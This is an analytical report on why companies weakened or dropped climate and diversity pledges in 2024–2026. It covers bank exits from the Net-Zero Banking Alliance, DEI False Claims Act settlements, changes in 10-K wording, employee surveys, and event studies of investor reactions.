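JPMorgan kept its lending targets, which cover far more emissions than the promise it dropped. These are intensity targets, which measure emissions per unit of output, so the bank can lend more to airlines and still meet its aviation target if the airlines buy more efficient planes. Its aviation figure had fallen by about 20% since 2021, mainly because clients modernized their fleets. The aluminum figure rose by 10.4%. Meeting the lending targets depends largely on what clients do, whereas JPMorgan would have had to spend its own money to keep the promise it dropped. This fits the cost explanation better than the legal one, since a Republican attorney general has little reason to object to how JPMorgan heats its branches.

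The Canadian banks also changed their targets more than a year after leaving the alliance. According to the summary of Marsh's *RBC, Scotiabank Scrap Emissions Targets for Oil and Gas Lending* (2026), their reasons included changes to US climate legislation and the lack of a Canadian emissions cap. The NZBA's founding text had said that banks were relying on governments to keep their own commitments. Government policy is a convenient reason for a bank that lends heavily to oil producers, but it has some merit, because a bank whose clients have no legal or financial reason to cut emissions can reach its target mainly by turning those clients away.

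HSBC and UBS weakened their climate targets while they were still members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, rather than after leaving. In February 2025, five months before it left, HSBC delayed its target for net-zero emissions in its own operations from 2030 to 2050. A month later, UBS delayed its target from 2025 to 2035.

*State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, covers 36 large banks. It found that the banks had become less ambitious overall in the past three years and that some had cancelled commitments. Banks were also setting far fewer targets for particular sectors than at the peak in 2022 and 2023, and none of those the Centre had been following set a new 2030 target in 2026. The cancellations are better evidence of retreat than the drop in new targets, because the NZBA's 18-month deadline for first targets probably accounts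 for much of the peak, and few companies would start on a 2030 target with four years to go.

### Retreats outside banking

Oil companies had begun to weaken their targets well before the election. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in February 2023, when energy prices were high after the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025 it dropped the target and planned to increase production. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone "too far, too fast". By then Elliott Management, an investment firm known for demanding changes at companies, had bought a large stake in BP. Shell had promised to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. In March 2024 it changed the 2030 target to 15 to 20% and dropped the 2035 target, because it was unsure how fast the energy transition would go.

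The pattern among companies that sell to consumers is less clear. In July 2024, Air New Zealand abandoned its 2030 target of cutting carbon intensity by about 29%. It blamed late deliveries of efficient aircraft and the price and scarcity of cleaner jet fuel. In May 2025, PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, citing obstacles outside its control.

Three of these four companies had weakened a target before November 2024, and they gave commercial or practical reasons. None of the three is American, and Texas had little influence over an airline based in Auckland. These cases show that targets could fail without pressure from US politics, but four companies are too few to establish a trend, and these four are among the better-known retreats.

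The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in a Harvard database that tracked climate targets from 2000 to 2024 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized US-listed companies. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and the rest did neither. The number of companies with targets fell 7%, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

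Nearly all of this happened before the election, much of it while the federal government was friendly to climate pledges. Companies would therefore have weakened many of the targets they weakened in 2025 even without Trump. The timing also suggests that voluntary targets were never as firm as their dates and percentages made them look.

### How many targets survived

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) covers 1,957 of the world's largest listed companies. Of these, 1,246 (64%) have a net-zero target, up from 417 in 2020. Across all the governments and companies Net Zero Tracker follows, 92% had the same or a similar target status as a year earlier. In the United States, the share of companies with a target fell from 52% to 51%. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) reports that 289 US companies still have a target, so one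 percentage point is about six companies.

Although the NZBA collapsed, American companies as a group have mostly kept their net-zero targets through two years of a hostile administration. Less demanding climate goals are even more common. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that about 84% of S&P 500 companies have climate goals.

But a count of targets doesn't show whether companies have weakened the ones they kept. Net Zero Tracker examined the world's 50 largest listed companies and found that more had weakened or dropped emissions targets than had strengthened them. Those that weakened targets set easier milestones, covered fewer of their emissions or began calling a commitment an aspiration. Most of this weakening and dropping has happened since 2024, especially at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. About 78% of companies with a net-zero target have a plan for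 reaching it, up from 69% a year earlier, but only 11% meet all seven of the researchers' minimum criteria.

Although the alliances collapsed, most companies' own net-zero targets survived, at least on paper. The retreat from targets was concentrated in finance and in oil and gas. Legal pressure can explain the retreat in finance, since officials had singled out financial firms for legal action, and cost can explain it in oil and gas, where companies had the most to lose from keeping their promises.

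### What critics and campaigners make of it

Critics of ESG regard the exits as the end of improper coordination. They argue that a bank may set any climate policy it likes but shouldn't agree on one with its competitors, and that voters never asked bankers to decide how much oil the country produces. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026) presents the settlement as a defense of the coal industry and of investors. Some critics quoted by NTD thought it was too soon to declare victory. That is reasonable if they object to the targets themselves, because most of the banks kept theirs.

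Campaigners see the banks' retreat as capitulation. Diogo Silva of BankTrack, which monitors what banks finance, said in Truthdig that banks abandon their policies "the moment political pressure mounts" and that only binding rules will be enough. Jeanne Martin of ShareAction, which campaigns for responsible investment, accused the biggest banks of choosing to "step away from accountability".

Officials and campaigners both believe that political pressure worked, and both have reason to say so, since officials want the credit and campaigners want laws. Neither side shows much interest in the possibility that many targets were already failing. Niko Lusiani, research director at the Rainforest Action Network, came closest to raising it when he said that the banks driving fossil fuel finance were doing so anyway, though Trump's policies might have played some role. The dates of the banks' departures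 don't show whether membership ever changed their lending.

### What the dates leave open

The order of events fits the legal explanation quite well for the climate alliances. US banks left first, and later leavers such as HSBC, Barclays and UBS also had large American businesses to protect. Most of the US banks gave up their membership but kept their targets. BlackRock cited legal inquiries as a reason for leaving. But the election and the lawsuit came only three weeks apart, so the dates don't show whether a bank left because it feared being sued or because it thought the public mood had turned.

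The reasons some banks later dropped their targets are less clear. The two retreats may have had different causes, with banks leaving the alliance for legal reasons and some later giving up targets because the targets had become too expensive or impossible to meet. Alternatively, membership in the alliance may have kept banks from dropping their targets. The campaigners' report described in Truthdig gives this second explanation, that the NZBA's collapse "freed banks to further unwind from climate targets". Wells Fargo, Royal Bank of Canada and Scotiabank all left first and dropped targets afterwards, which fits both explanations. HSBC weakened a target in February 2025 while still a member, which is slight evidence against the second, but that target covered its own operations, and the alliance was about lending. Testing the two explanations would require comparing banks that left early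 with similar banks that stayed until the end, to see whether the early leavers gave up more of their targets.

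## Diversity programs: legal pressure, company filings and surveys

Companies could not drop their diversity promises as easily as banks could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by sending a letter, because the legal risk came from how companies hired, promoted and paid their own staff. That risk grew greatly between 2023 and 2026, especially for companies that sell to the federal government.

### How diversity programs became a legal risk

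In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering race in admissions. Employers are subject to a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which already prohibited racial discrimination at work. But opponents of corporate diversity programs took the ruling as a sign that they could win in court.

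The campaigns of 2024 mostly put pressure on companies through customers and investors instead. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, used social media to attack companies with many conservative customers, including the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply, the tractor maker John Deere and Harley-Davidson. All three soon cut back their diversity programs. In April 2024 Unilever, the British consumer goods company, scaled back a pledge to spend £1.7 billion a year with diverse businesses. Katz and Braswell, in *The Deepening DEI Dilemma*, attribute the change to investors who objected to its "woke" policies.

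Executive Order 14173, which Trump signed on January 21, 2025, ended the affirmative action requirements for federal contractors and made them certify that they ran no DEI programs that "violate any applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws". *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* (Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy) points out that the order didn't define the conduct it prohibited. Contractors therefore had to judge for themselves whether their programs were legal before certifying. That July, the Justice Department published examples of prohibited conduct, including preferential hiring and race-based training sessions.

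The certification matters because of the False Claims Act, a law from 1863 that the government normally uses against contractors who cheat it. Applied to a diversity program, it works like this:

1. A company certifies, as a condition of a federal contract, that it doesn't discriminate by race or sex.
2. It runs a program that the government considers discriminatory, such as bonuses tied to demographic targets.
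3. It asks for payment under the contract. If it knew that the certification was false, the request may be a false claim.
4. The government must also show that the falsehood was "material", meaning roughly that it mattered to the decision to pay.
5. If the government wins, it can recover up to triple its loss, plus penalties. A private whistleblower can start the case and take a share of the money.

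How much a company stands to lose depends on how a court measures the government's loss. Suppose a contractor bills the government $50 million for software. If discrimination in its bonus scheme made the work worth 2% less, the government lost $1 million and can recover triple that, or $3 million. But the government could argue that it lost the whole $50 million, because it would not have paid a company it knew was discriminating. If the court agreed, the government could recover $150 million. The companies that have settled so far did not test which measure a court would accept.

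In May 2025 the Justice Department launched its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases, and encouraged people who knew of discrimination by recipients of federal money to sue. Executive Order 14398 strengthened the department's position in March 2026. *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026) requires contractors and their subcontractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order defines these as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, promotion, supplier contracts, training and the use of company resources. Contractors must give the contracting agency access to their books and report subcontractors who may be breaking the rule. An agency can cancel the contract of a company that breaks the rule and bar it from future contracts. Contractors also acknowledge in advance that compliance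 is material to payment, which makes materiality easier for the government to prove in a fraud case, although Delikat and colleagues note that courts may still examine it. Agencies had until July 24, 2026 to add the clause to existing contracts, according to the law firm McDermott (2026).

The initiative's first settlement came on April 10, 2026, as the National Law Review reported. IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043. The Justice Department alleged in *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* that IBM had tied bonuses to demographic targets and set race and sex goals for its business units. It also objected to IBM's "diverse interview slates" and to training and mentoring restricted by race or sex. IBM admitted nothing, and no court decided whether it had broken the law. The allegations went back to 2019, so the government was relying on anti-discrimination terms that were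 in federal contracts before either of Trump's orders. Much of the liability therefore predated the orders, which made the threat of enforcement more visible and easier to carry out.

Three larger settlements followed.

| Company | Date | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | April 2026 | $17.1 million | Bonuses tied to demographic targets, and training limited by race or sex |
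| Deloitte | August 2026 | $21.5 million | Hiring, promotion and staffing decisions shaped by workforce goals it didn't publish |
| Accenture | September 2026 | $25 million | Use of race or sex in hiring at its federal contracting subsidiary |
| Lockheed Martin | November 2026 | $29.5 million | Pressure on managers to change bonus nominations by race |

Whistleblowers were important in at least two of these cases. An outside group brought the claims against Deloitte, according to ESG Dive. Olson (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims* that Tim Booher, a former Lockheed Martin vice president, will receive $4.4 million, a fifth of the $22 million the company is paying the government. Booher resigned in May 2023 and took the allegations to a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, in July 2024.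 A company can therefore face a case years later because of one manager who left unhappy, even if it has since closed the program.

The four settlements come to about $93 million, which is not much for companies of this size. IBM had performed billions of dollars in government contracts, according to the Washington Examiner's *IBM’s $17 million DEI settlement is a wakeup call for federal contractors* (2026). Losing access to contracts is the more serious threat. Take a contractor that earns $200 million a year in profit from federal work, with a 10% chance of a $20 million settlement and a 1% chance of a three-year ban (these figures are only illustrative). The settlement risk costs it $2 million on average, and the risk of a ban costs three times as much:

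0.10 × $20 million = $2 million

0.01 × 3 × $200 million = $6 million

The government's power as a customer isn't limited to diversity, and the Pentagon has also used it to put pressure on Anthropic.

Companies without federal contracts faced less legal risk, but Title VII applies to them too. In 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier in some parts of the country for members of majority groups to bring discrimination claims. The EEOC sued a Coca-Cola bottler over a networking event to which it had invited only women, and went to court to obtain records of Nike's diversity programs. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, told the 500 largest US companies in a letter that programs under new labels such as "Belonging" might also be unlawful.

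### The government's case, and the reply that companies misjudged the risk

The government argues that because Title VII protects everyone, it is discrimination to tie a bonus to how many minority managers a department has, or to bar white employees from a course, whatever the company calls these practices. This argument is strongest when a benefit depends directly on race, as in some of the allegations against IBM. It is weaker against wider recruiting or checks for unequal pay, which needn't disadvantage anyone.

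Lockheed Martin's case was harder to classify. Under its written policy, the company used statistics to flag lists of bonus nominees with an unusual racial or sex composition, then asked managers to check that they had chosen on merit, without considering race or sex. The Justice Department alleged that in practice managers came under pressure to add or remove people by race, which Lockheed Martin denied. A careful policy may therefore offer little protection if staff follow it badly, and the head office may not find out until a former employee sues.

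None of the settlements establishes that the programs were illegal. Schneider and Stauber (2026) make this point about Deloitte in *DOJ Announces Second DEI-Related False Claims Act Settlement*, and they describe the case as a guide to what the government will pursue next. Deloitte denied the allegations, and so did Accenture, as Millward (2026) reports in *Accenture Settles DOJ DEI Case For $25M, Denies Wrongdoing*. Companies that could lose their government contracts have good reasons to settle even when the case against them is weak, so the settlements are better evidence of the government's leverage than of what the law requires.

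Trump's Council of Economic Advisers also argues that diversity programs make companies less productive, and devotes a chapter of its *Economic Report of the President* (2026) to the claim. The council used federal data on the share of Black, Hispanic and indigenous people in management, by industry, state and year. Industries that had promoted more minority managers were about 2.7% less productive, according to Fox Business' *White House study says DEI policies cost US economy*. Gillmore (2026) reported in the Epoch Times that the estimated cost to the economy was about $94 billion a year, or $1,160 for a family with two working adults.

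Executive Order 14398 argues that DEI raises contractors' costs and that contractors pass these costs on to the government. This claim also serves a legal purpose, because the order relies on a federal purchasing law whose stated purpose is economy and efficiency in contracting.

The evidence for the productivity claim is thin. The share of minority managers can also rise because the workforce changes or companies discriminate less, so it doesn't measure DEI programs. Industries that promoted minority managers faster may also have become less productive for unrelated reasons. Fair360's *The President’s Economic Report Claims That DEI Cost the Economy $1.9 Trillion* replies that the chapter's own findings suggest the opposite. Fair360 works with companies' inclusion staff, so it isn't neutral either.

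Directors have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks to the company. Fairfax and Martinez (2026) argue in *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* that many boards treated DEI as a passing political issue, expanding it in 2020 and abandoning it in 2025 without weighing the risks of either step. They don't dispute that companies faced a real legal threat.

Fairfax and Martinez list several ways that retreat can itself create legal trouble. Many companies had written their diversity commitments into securities filings, executive pay plans and the duties of board committees. A company that drops them may face claims that it misled investors, as Wells Fargo did when shareholders alleged that it had held sham interviews with diverse candidates. It may also lose staff and customers, and they cite the boycott of Target as an example. They say boards should have compared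 the risks of keeping and dropping their programs, but not that every company should have kept them.

In terms of the model, these companies counted the expected penalty for keeping a program but overlooked the penalty for dropping it. The later settlements support part of this, because they covered conduct as far back as 2017, which companies couldn't undo by closing a program in 2025. But IBM received credit for ending or changing programs, so retreat had some legal value even for past conduct. It is also hard to know how carefully boards weighed the tradeoffs. Fairfax and Martinez point to the lack of public discussion, but a board that had taken legal advice about fraud claims would be unlikely to publish it.

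### What company filings show

US public companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so researchers can compare thousands of companies from year to year. Companies word these reports with some care because false statements in them can lead to lawsuits.

*The Political Economy of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (McCarty and Steel, 2026) uses by far the largest collection, 1,694,664 securities disclosures from 15,105 publicly traded companies, to explain the rise and fall of DEI commitments.

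While corporate commitments were on the rise, the political ideology of a company's leaders strongly and persistently predicted its commitments. McCarty and Steel argue that the relationship is plausibly causal. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that executives sometimes use a company to pursue their own causes.

Greater ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was also associated with more DEI commitments during the years when the three firms vocally supported DEI. McCarty and Steel found this both across companies and within the same company as its ownership changed. The pattern across companies could arise because the three own more of certain kinds of company. Following the same company removes the effect of anything about it that stays fixed, but the result is still an association, since a company's size or business can change along with its ownership. The findings suggest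 that these shareholders were a constituency for diversity pledges, at least for a while.

In 2025, federal contractors pulled back more than other companies, as one would expect if Trump's orders mattered. But the retreat was broad, and McCarty and Steel conclude that larger political, legal and social forces were also important. Suppose contractors had cut their DEI language by 40% and other companies by 30% (again, invented figures). The comparison would attribute the extra 10 points to federal contracts but would not explain the 30% cut common to both groups.

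That shared part could come from lost interest in diversity or from legal threats that reached all companies, such as EEOC investigations and private lawsuits. The contractor gap therefore probably understates the total effect of legal pressure. The gap isn't a strict minimum, though, because contractors also differ from other companies in their industries, customers and staff.

Word counts give a better idea of the scale. *Sentiment and Sustainability* (Artiga Gonzalez, Calluzzo and Gopal, 2025) compares the 10-Ks of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US-listed companies. Among companies that filed in both years, the average number of DEI words fell 24.4%, from 76.6 in 2024 to 57.9 in 2025. The average number of environmental words fell from 37.6 to 36.0, a change that was not statistically significant.

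The contrast counts against the idea that companies were simply reacting to a general turn against ESG, which should have affected both DEI and climate. The federal campaign against DEI reached companies in every industry, while the legal campaign against climate pledges had concentrated on finance. Use of DEI words fell by similar amounts at companies based in Democratic states (25%) and Republican ones (24%), which suggests that local opinion mattered little. Larger companies may have made bigger cuts because they are more visible targets, although they also had more to cut.

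The study's list of DEI words includes "exclude", whose use fell sharply but which can appear in a 10-K for reasons unrelated to diversity. Five Canadian banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance help fund the institute that published the study, but the word list probably affected the result more than the funding did.

Companies can also change what they say about a subject without mentioning it less often. A company that replaces a promise to cut emissions with a warning about climate lawsuits, for example, may use the word "climate" just as often. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DEI and ESG Have Shifted from Opportunities to Risks in Corporate Disclosures* (2025) describes a study of 10-Ks from 702 companies in 2024 and 2025. As its title indicates, companies moved from presenting DEI and ESG as opportunities to presenting them as risks.

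By 2026 the change in diversity language was much larger. Delikat and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Orrick, examined the 10-Ks of the S&P 500, the index of the largest US-listed companies. In 2024, 97% had some diversity-related disclosure and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term. Among the 417 companies that filed in the first three months of 2026, 55% had such a disclosure and 8% used such a term.

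The 2026 figures leave out 83 companies that hadn't yet filed, but these can't change the picture much. Even if all 83 went on to use "DEI", the share for the whole index would only be 23%:

(0.08 × 417 + 83) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.23

Nearly all of these companies filed before Executive Order 14398, and all filed before the IBM settlement. The threat of prosecution was apparently enough to make most of them drop the term before any company had paid under the initiative.

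Companies' mentions of hiring goals, diverse interview slates and employee groups, which had attracted the most scrutiny from the administration, fell significantly. Disclosures about equal pay stayed about the same. Among companies that still wrote about diversity in 2026, 75% used the word "inclusion", 53% used "culture" and 40% used "diversity".

Other counts show the same trend. Katz and Braswell cite a review of 10-Ks in which 53% of the 100 largest US public companies made material changes to their DEI messaging, structure or terminology in 2025. The share of S&P 500 companies with any policy on considering diversity when choosing directors fell from about half in 2024 to a quarter in 2025. Part of that drop may instead be due to a federal appeals court striking down Nasdaq's board diversity rule in December 2024.

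*DEI in Transition* (2025), by the business research group The Conference Board, also found a sharp decline in DEI terms in major S&P 500 filings. It compared the first six months of each year from 2020 to 2025. A fall between early 2024 and early 2025 could have begun before or after the November election, so these counts can't show how much Trump's victory contributed.

Executive pay is a more concrete measure than vocabulary, because one can check whether a bonus formula includes diversity. McDonald's, Nike and Starbucks had all linked executives' pay to the representation of women and minorities in leadership. Fairfax and Martinez report that companies later abandoned such links. Legal pressure is a plausible reason, since the practices the government cited against IBM included a bonus tied to demographic targets. Activist shareholders also targeted such bonuses, although their anti-DEI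 proposals won less than 5% of the vote on average.

Companies have also withdrawn from outside ratings. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, rates companies' workplace policies in its Corporate Equality Index. Fortune 500 companies cut their public disclosure of diversity and inclusion efforts by 65% in 2026, according to the group's figures as reported by People of Color in Tech. A company can stop filling in the index's questionnaire and still keep its benefits for same-sex couples, so the drop reflects openness more than policy.

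### What employees report

Catalyst and New York University's Meltzer Center surveyed 2,267 employees and leaders at medium and large US organizations between January 13 and February 5, 2026, asking how their employers' inclusion efforts had changed over the past three years. Catalyst reported the results in *Most US companies remain committed to fair and inclusive workplaces* (2026).

| Employer | Decreased efforts | Increased efforts |
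|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor | 51% | 32% |
| Not a federal contractor | 20% | 52% |

The large difference between contractors and other employers matches what McCarty and Steel found by a different method. David Glasgow of the Meltzer Center concluded that scrutiny of contractors had done more to cause the cuts than the general legal climate had. That seems right for the cuts in this survey, but the three-year period it covers began before the Supreme Court's ruling on admissions, so some of the cuts may predate Trump's orders.

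Companies also signaled retreat more often than they carried it out. Among all respondents, 55% said their employer had publicly signaled a retreat and 34% said it had reduced its work, so at least 21% reported a signal but no reduction.

These figures are based on employees' impressions, and employees may not notice a canceled program in another department. Some may not know whether their employer has a federal contract. If the 34% and the contractor figures come from the same question, about 45% of the sample worked for contractors, which seems rather high.

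More seriously, only people who said their company had DEI programs could take the survey. That probably excluded staff at many companies that had abolished theirs, so the survey likely understates how often companies did so. If contractors were more likely than other companies to abolish their programs, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the survey shows.

The sponsors also have an interest in the result. Catalyst promotes women's advancement at work and the Meltzer Center promotes diversity and inclusion, so both would prefer to find that inclusion work continues and that the government is to blame where it doesn't. The survey's most favorable figure, that 80% of employers remain committed, warrants particular caution because it comes from people whose employers already had DEI programs. The contractor gap is more reliable because any tendency to flatter employers should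 affect contractors and other companies about equally.

### Silence, renaming or abandonment

A 10-K without the term "DEI" looks much the same whether the company has closed its programs, renamed them or stopped mentioning them. In its 2024 report, Meta gave figures for the share of "underrepresented people" in its workforce. In its 2025 report, it omitted those figures and mentioned changes to its diversity programs "in light of the shifting legal and policy landscape". Artiga Gonzalez and colleagues note that Meta still tracks the figures. The two filings show that Meta's programs changed, but not which ones remain.

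Word counts are also poor evidence of what companies were doing before the retreat. *Diversity Washing* (Baker et al., 2024) found that companies whose statements exaggerated their diversity efforts were more likely to commit discrimination violations, so a company that deletes its statements may have been doing little for diversity when it made them.

Both sides of the dispute agree that many companies kept the work and dropped the label, which Catalyst presents as quiet commitment and opponents of DEI present as evasion. 1792 Exchange, a conservative group, rates the 100 largest federal contractors on their DEI commitments, and The Washington Times (2026) used its database to argue that their changes were "more limited than they appear". Executive Order 14398 similarly accuses some companies of trying to conceal their DEI activities. Both Catalyst and the administration have reason to exaggerate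 how much survives, since Catalyst wants to reassure supporters and the administration wants to justify further enforcement. Katz and Braswell, whose law firm advises large companies, also say that many retained their practices while cutting back public statements.

### How far legal pressure explains the retreat

The legal explanation predicts that the most exposed companies will retreat first and furthest. Contractors did retreat further, and within weeks of Executive Order 14173, large defense contractors were deleting web pages and earlier claims of "unwavering" commitment to diversity, according to Breaking Defense's *DEI, DOA* (2025). The legal explanation also predicts that many companies will drop the label but keep the work, as the survey and the lawyers' accounts suggest they have.

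Cost is a less likely explanation for the change in language. A company saves almost nothing by deleting "DEI" from its annual report, yet most of the S&P 500 did so within two years. Companies may still have closed some programs to save money, but word counts wouldn't show that.

Tractor Supply, John Deere and Harley-Davidson retreated from their diversity programs before the 2024 election, under pressure from a campaign aimed at their customers. Many of those customers may have disliked the programs, so these early cases suggest that customer opinion mattered at least as much as the law.

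Legal pressure can also make a pledge's supporters withdraw. The three largest asset managers had backed diversity pledges, and in November 2024 Texas and other states sued them over climate. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, stopped considering some diversity factors in its recommendations soon after Executive Order 14173. In May 2026 four states sued the firm, alleging that it put ESG and DEI ahead of shareholders' interests. If a company drops its diversity targets because its largest shareholders no longer mention them, those shareholders may have stopped for legal reasons.

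The retreat probably spread partly because companies followed one another. In 2025 only 4% of financial companies in the S&P 500 removed diversity from their 10-Ks entirely, compared with 19% of the whole index, and most of the others revised the text. By early 2026 the difference had almost disappeared, and only 9% of financial companies still used "DEI" or similar language. Using the term attracted no attention when 90% of large companies did so. Only about 33 of the 417 companies that filed in early 2026 still used it, which makes them easier for officials and activists to target.

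## How investors and customers responded

A pledge has a constituency only if somebody punishes the company for dropping it. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against directors, and customers can shop elsewhere, so any punishment for dropping climate and diversity pledges should be visible in share prices, votes or sales.

### How an event study works

Economists measure the reaction of share prices with an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict from that what the shares would have returned in the few days around an announcement, and attribute the difference to the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

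abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is how strongly the shares respond to the market, and alpha is the small daily return they tend to earn whatever the market does. Researchers usually estimate both from several months of trading before the event, then add up the abnormal returns for the days around it.

Take an invented bank with an alpha of 0.02% and a beta of 1.2 that announces it is leaving a climate alliance.

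| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.92% | +0.30% |
| Announcement | −1.00% | −1.18% | −1.68% | −0.50% |
| Day after | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.30% | −0.20% |
| Total | −0.10% | −0.06% | −0.46% | −0.40% |

If the bank is worth $100 billion, an abnormal return of −0.40% is a loss of $400 million, but it could easily be chance. If the bank's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%, the three-day total has a standard deviation of about 2.1% (1.2% × √3), which is much larger than the 0.40% fall. Averaging over more banks reduces the noise, so an average move of about 0.9% would be significant at the usual 5% level with 20 unrelated banks, and about 0.4% with 100. Big banks tend to move together, so the actual thresholds are higher.

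A null result can therefore mean that the sample was too small to reveal an effect, that investors were indifferent, or that they expected the news. If investors already thought a bank was 75% likely to leave, and leaving would add 2% to its value, the announcement would add only 0.5%. Opposing effects can also cancel out. A bank that leaves may lose some customers but avoid a lawsuit, and its share price will reflect only the net result.

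### Share prices and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Investors seem to have disliked the Net-Zero Banking Alliance from the start. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that the founding members lost about 2% of their value on average when they joined in April 2021. Investors did not react significantly when other banks joined later or when banks left. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem think investors first saw the commitments as credible but costly, then stopped believing in them as the alliance weakened its rules and lost members.

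The 2% fall is evidence against the idea that shareholders supported the climate pledges. Some may have wanted the pledges and accepted the cost, but investors as a whole evidently expected banks to earn less. The fall also counts against the explanation that the pledges were empty, because investors have no reason to value a bank less for a promise that costs it nothing. However, the founding members all joined at the launch, so other news about large banks that day could account for part of the fall.

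The lack of reaction to later signings is harder to interpret. The pledge may have lost credibility, or investors may simply have expected more banks to join once 43 had.

Hartanto and colleagues studied the exits between December 2024 and August 2025, using a sample of 102 listed banks. On average, the banks that left had no statistically or economically meaningful abnormal return. This estimate is based on those banks alone, and there were probably far fewer than 102 of them.

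On several exit dates, however, shares in the banks that stayed fell, as one would expect in a cascade. Hartanto and colleagues conclude that once the alliance began to lose credibility, investors came to see continued membership as lowering a bank's value. These results call for some caution, because testing 20 dates at the 5% level should produce about one false positive.

Investors tended to react more favorably when US banks left than when others did. These banks had the most to gain from placating Republican officials, so the pattern fits the legal explanation. But investors may have been buying US bank shares that winter for other reasons, such as hopes of lighter regulation, and adjusting for overall market movements would remove only part of that effect.

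Investors may also have expected the exits to help the banks' clients. *An Event Study on the Impact of Sustainability Announcements* (Mäki, 2025), a student thesis, compared the 100 largest high-emission companies with the 100 largest green ones around Bank of America's exit on December 31, 2024. The high-emission companies gained over windows of five and ten days, while the green ones showed no significant reaction. Because the comparison covers only one event, a change in the oil price around New Year could have produced the same result.

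Neither study of the banks themselves found that their share prices fell because they left. A backlash big enough to hurt profits should have lowered those prices, unless investors' relief about lawsuits offset it.

### Companies that kept their diversity programs

Some investors once valued diversity programs. In December 2021 Florida announced the Stop WOKE Act, which restricted DEI programs in private companies. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025) found that affected companies lost 0.4% to 1.2% of their market value compared with unaffected ones. The losses were concentrated at companies whose investors cared more about social issues, while the other companies gained. The pattern reversed when a federal court blocked the law in August 2022, which makes coincidence less likely. Shareholders can therefore disagree even when the average effect is near zero.

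Hanna Folsz of Stanford and Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley compared S&P 500 companies that kept their DEI programs after Executive Order 14173 with those that cut them back. They published the study, *Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI*, on August 14, 2026 (ESG Dive, 2026).

The companies were hard to classify. Grumbach told HR Dive that executives sometimes contradict themselves, and that a company may rename a program "operational success" but otherwise leave it alone. The researchers therefore classified companies in four ways, using executives' statements, 10-K filings, shareholder votes on DEI and the DEI Watch database. Apple, Costco, Delta and Microsoft were among the companies that kept their DEI commitments, while Citigroup, IBM, Target and Walmart were among those that cut back.

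In 2024, 395 of the 500 companies had some form of DEI, and about 215 had programs with real rules and procedures, Grumbach told The Emancipator (2026). Only 54 kept their programs after the order. This is hard to reconcile with the Catalyst survey, in which 80% of employers remained committed. Much of the gap probably exists because the two sources counted different things, since employees may still see their company as committed to DEI after it stops defending DEI in public.

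Companies that kept DEI performed about as well as those that retreated from it. Folsz and Grumbach measured abnormal returns by comparing each company with others of the same size in the same industry. Stock returns were "indistinguishable", though slightly stronger for companies that kept DEI in some analyses. The average effect on revenue was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*.

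Most coverage, such as CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them*, treated this as good news for those companies. The Emancipator went further and wrote that consumers had "rewarded" them, but an average revenue effect of zero doesn't support that. The paper's title also covers only half of the finding. Companies that dropped DEI saw no market penalty either, which matters more for judging whether investors and customers supported the pledges.

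Grumbach defended a causal reading of the results in HR Brew's *Anti-DEI activists warned ‘go woke, go broke,’ but the data says otherwise*, calling the comparison "apples to apples". The adjustments for size and industry help, but companies chose whether to keep their programs. A retailer with liberal customers and few federal contracts had good reason to keep its program, while a defense contractor had good reason not to. That the companies that kept their programs came to no harm doesn't show that those that cut back would have been equally safe had they kept theirs.

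Misclassifying companies would also shrink the measured difference. If the true gap between the groups were 5 percentage points and a fifth of the companies in each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be only 3 points. Stock returns are also noisy. Suppose companies' yearly abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the study compares 54 keepers with 150 others. A gap of less than about 8 points a year would be hard to distinguish from chance. Revenue usually varies less, so the revenue result is probably more informative.

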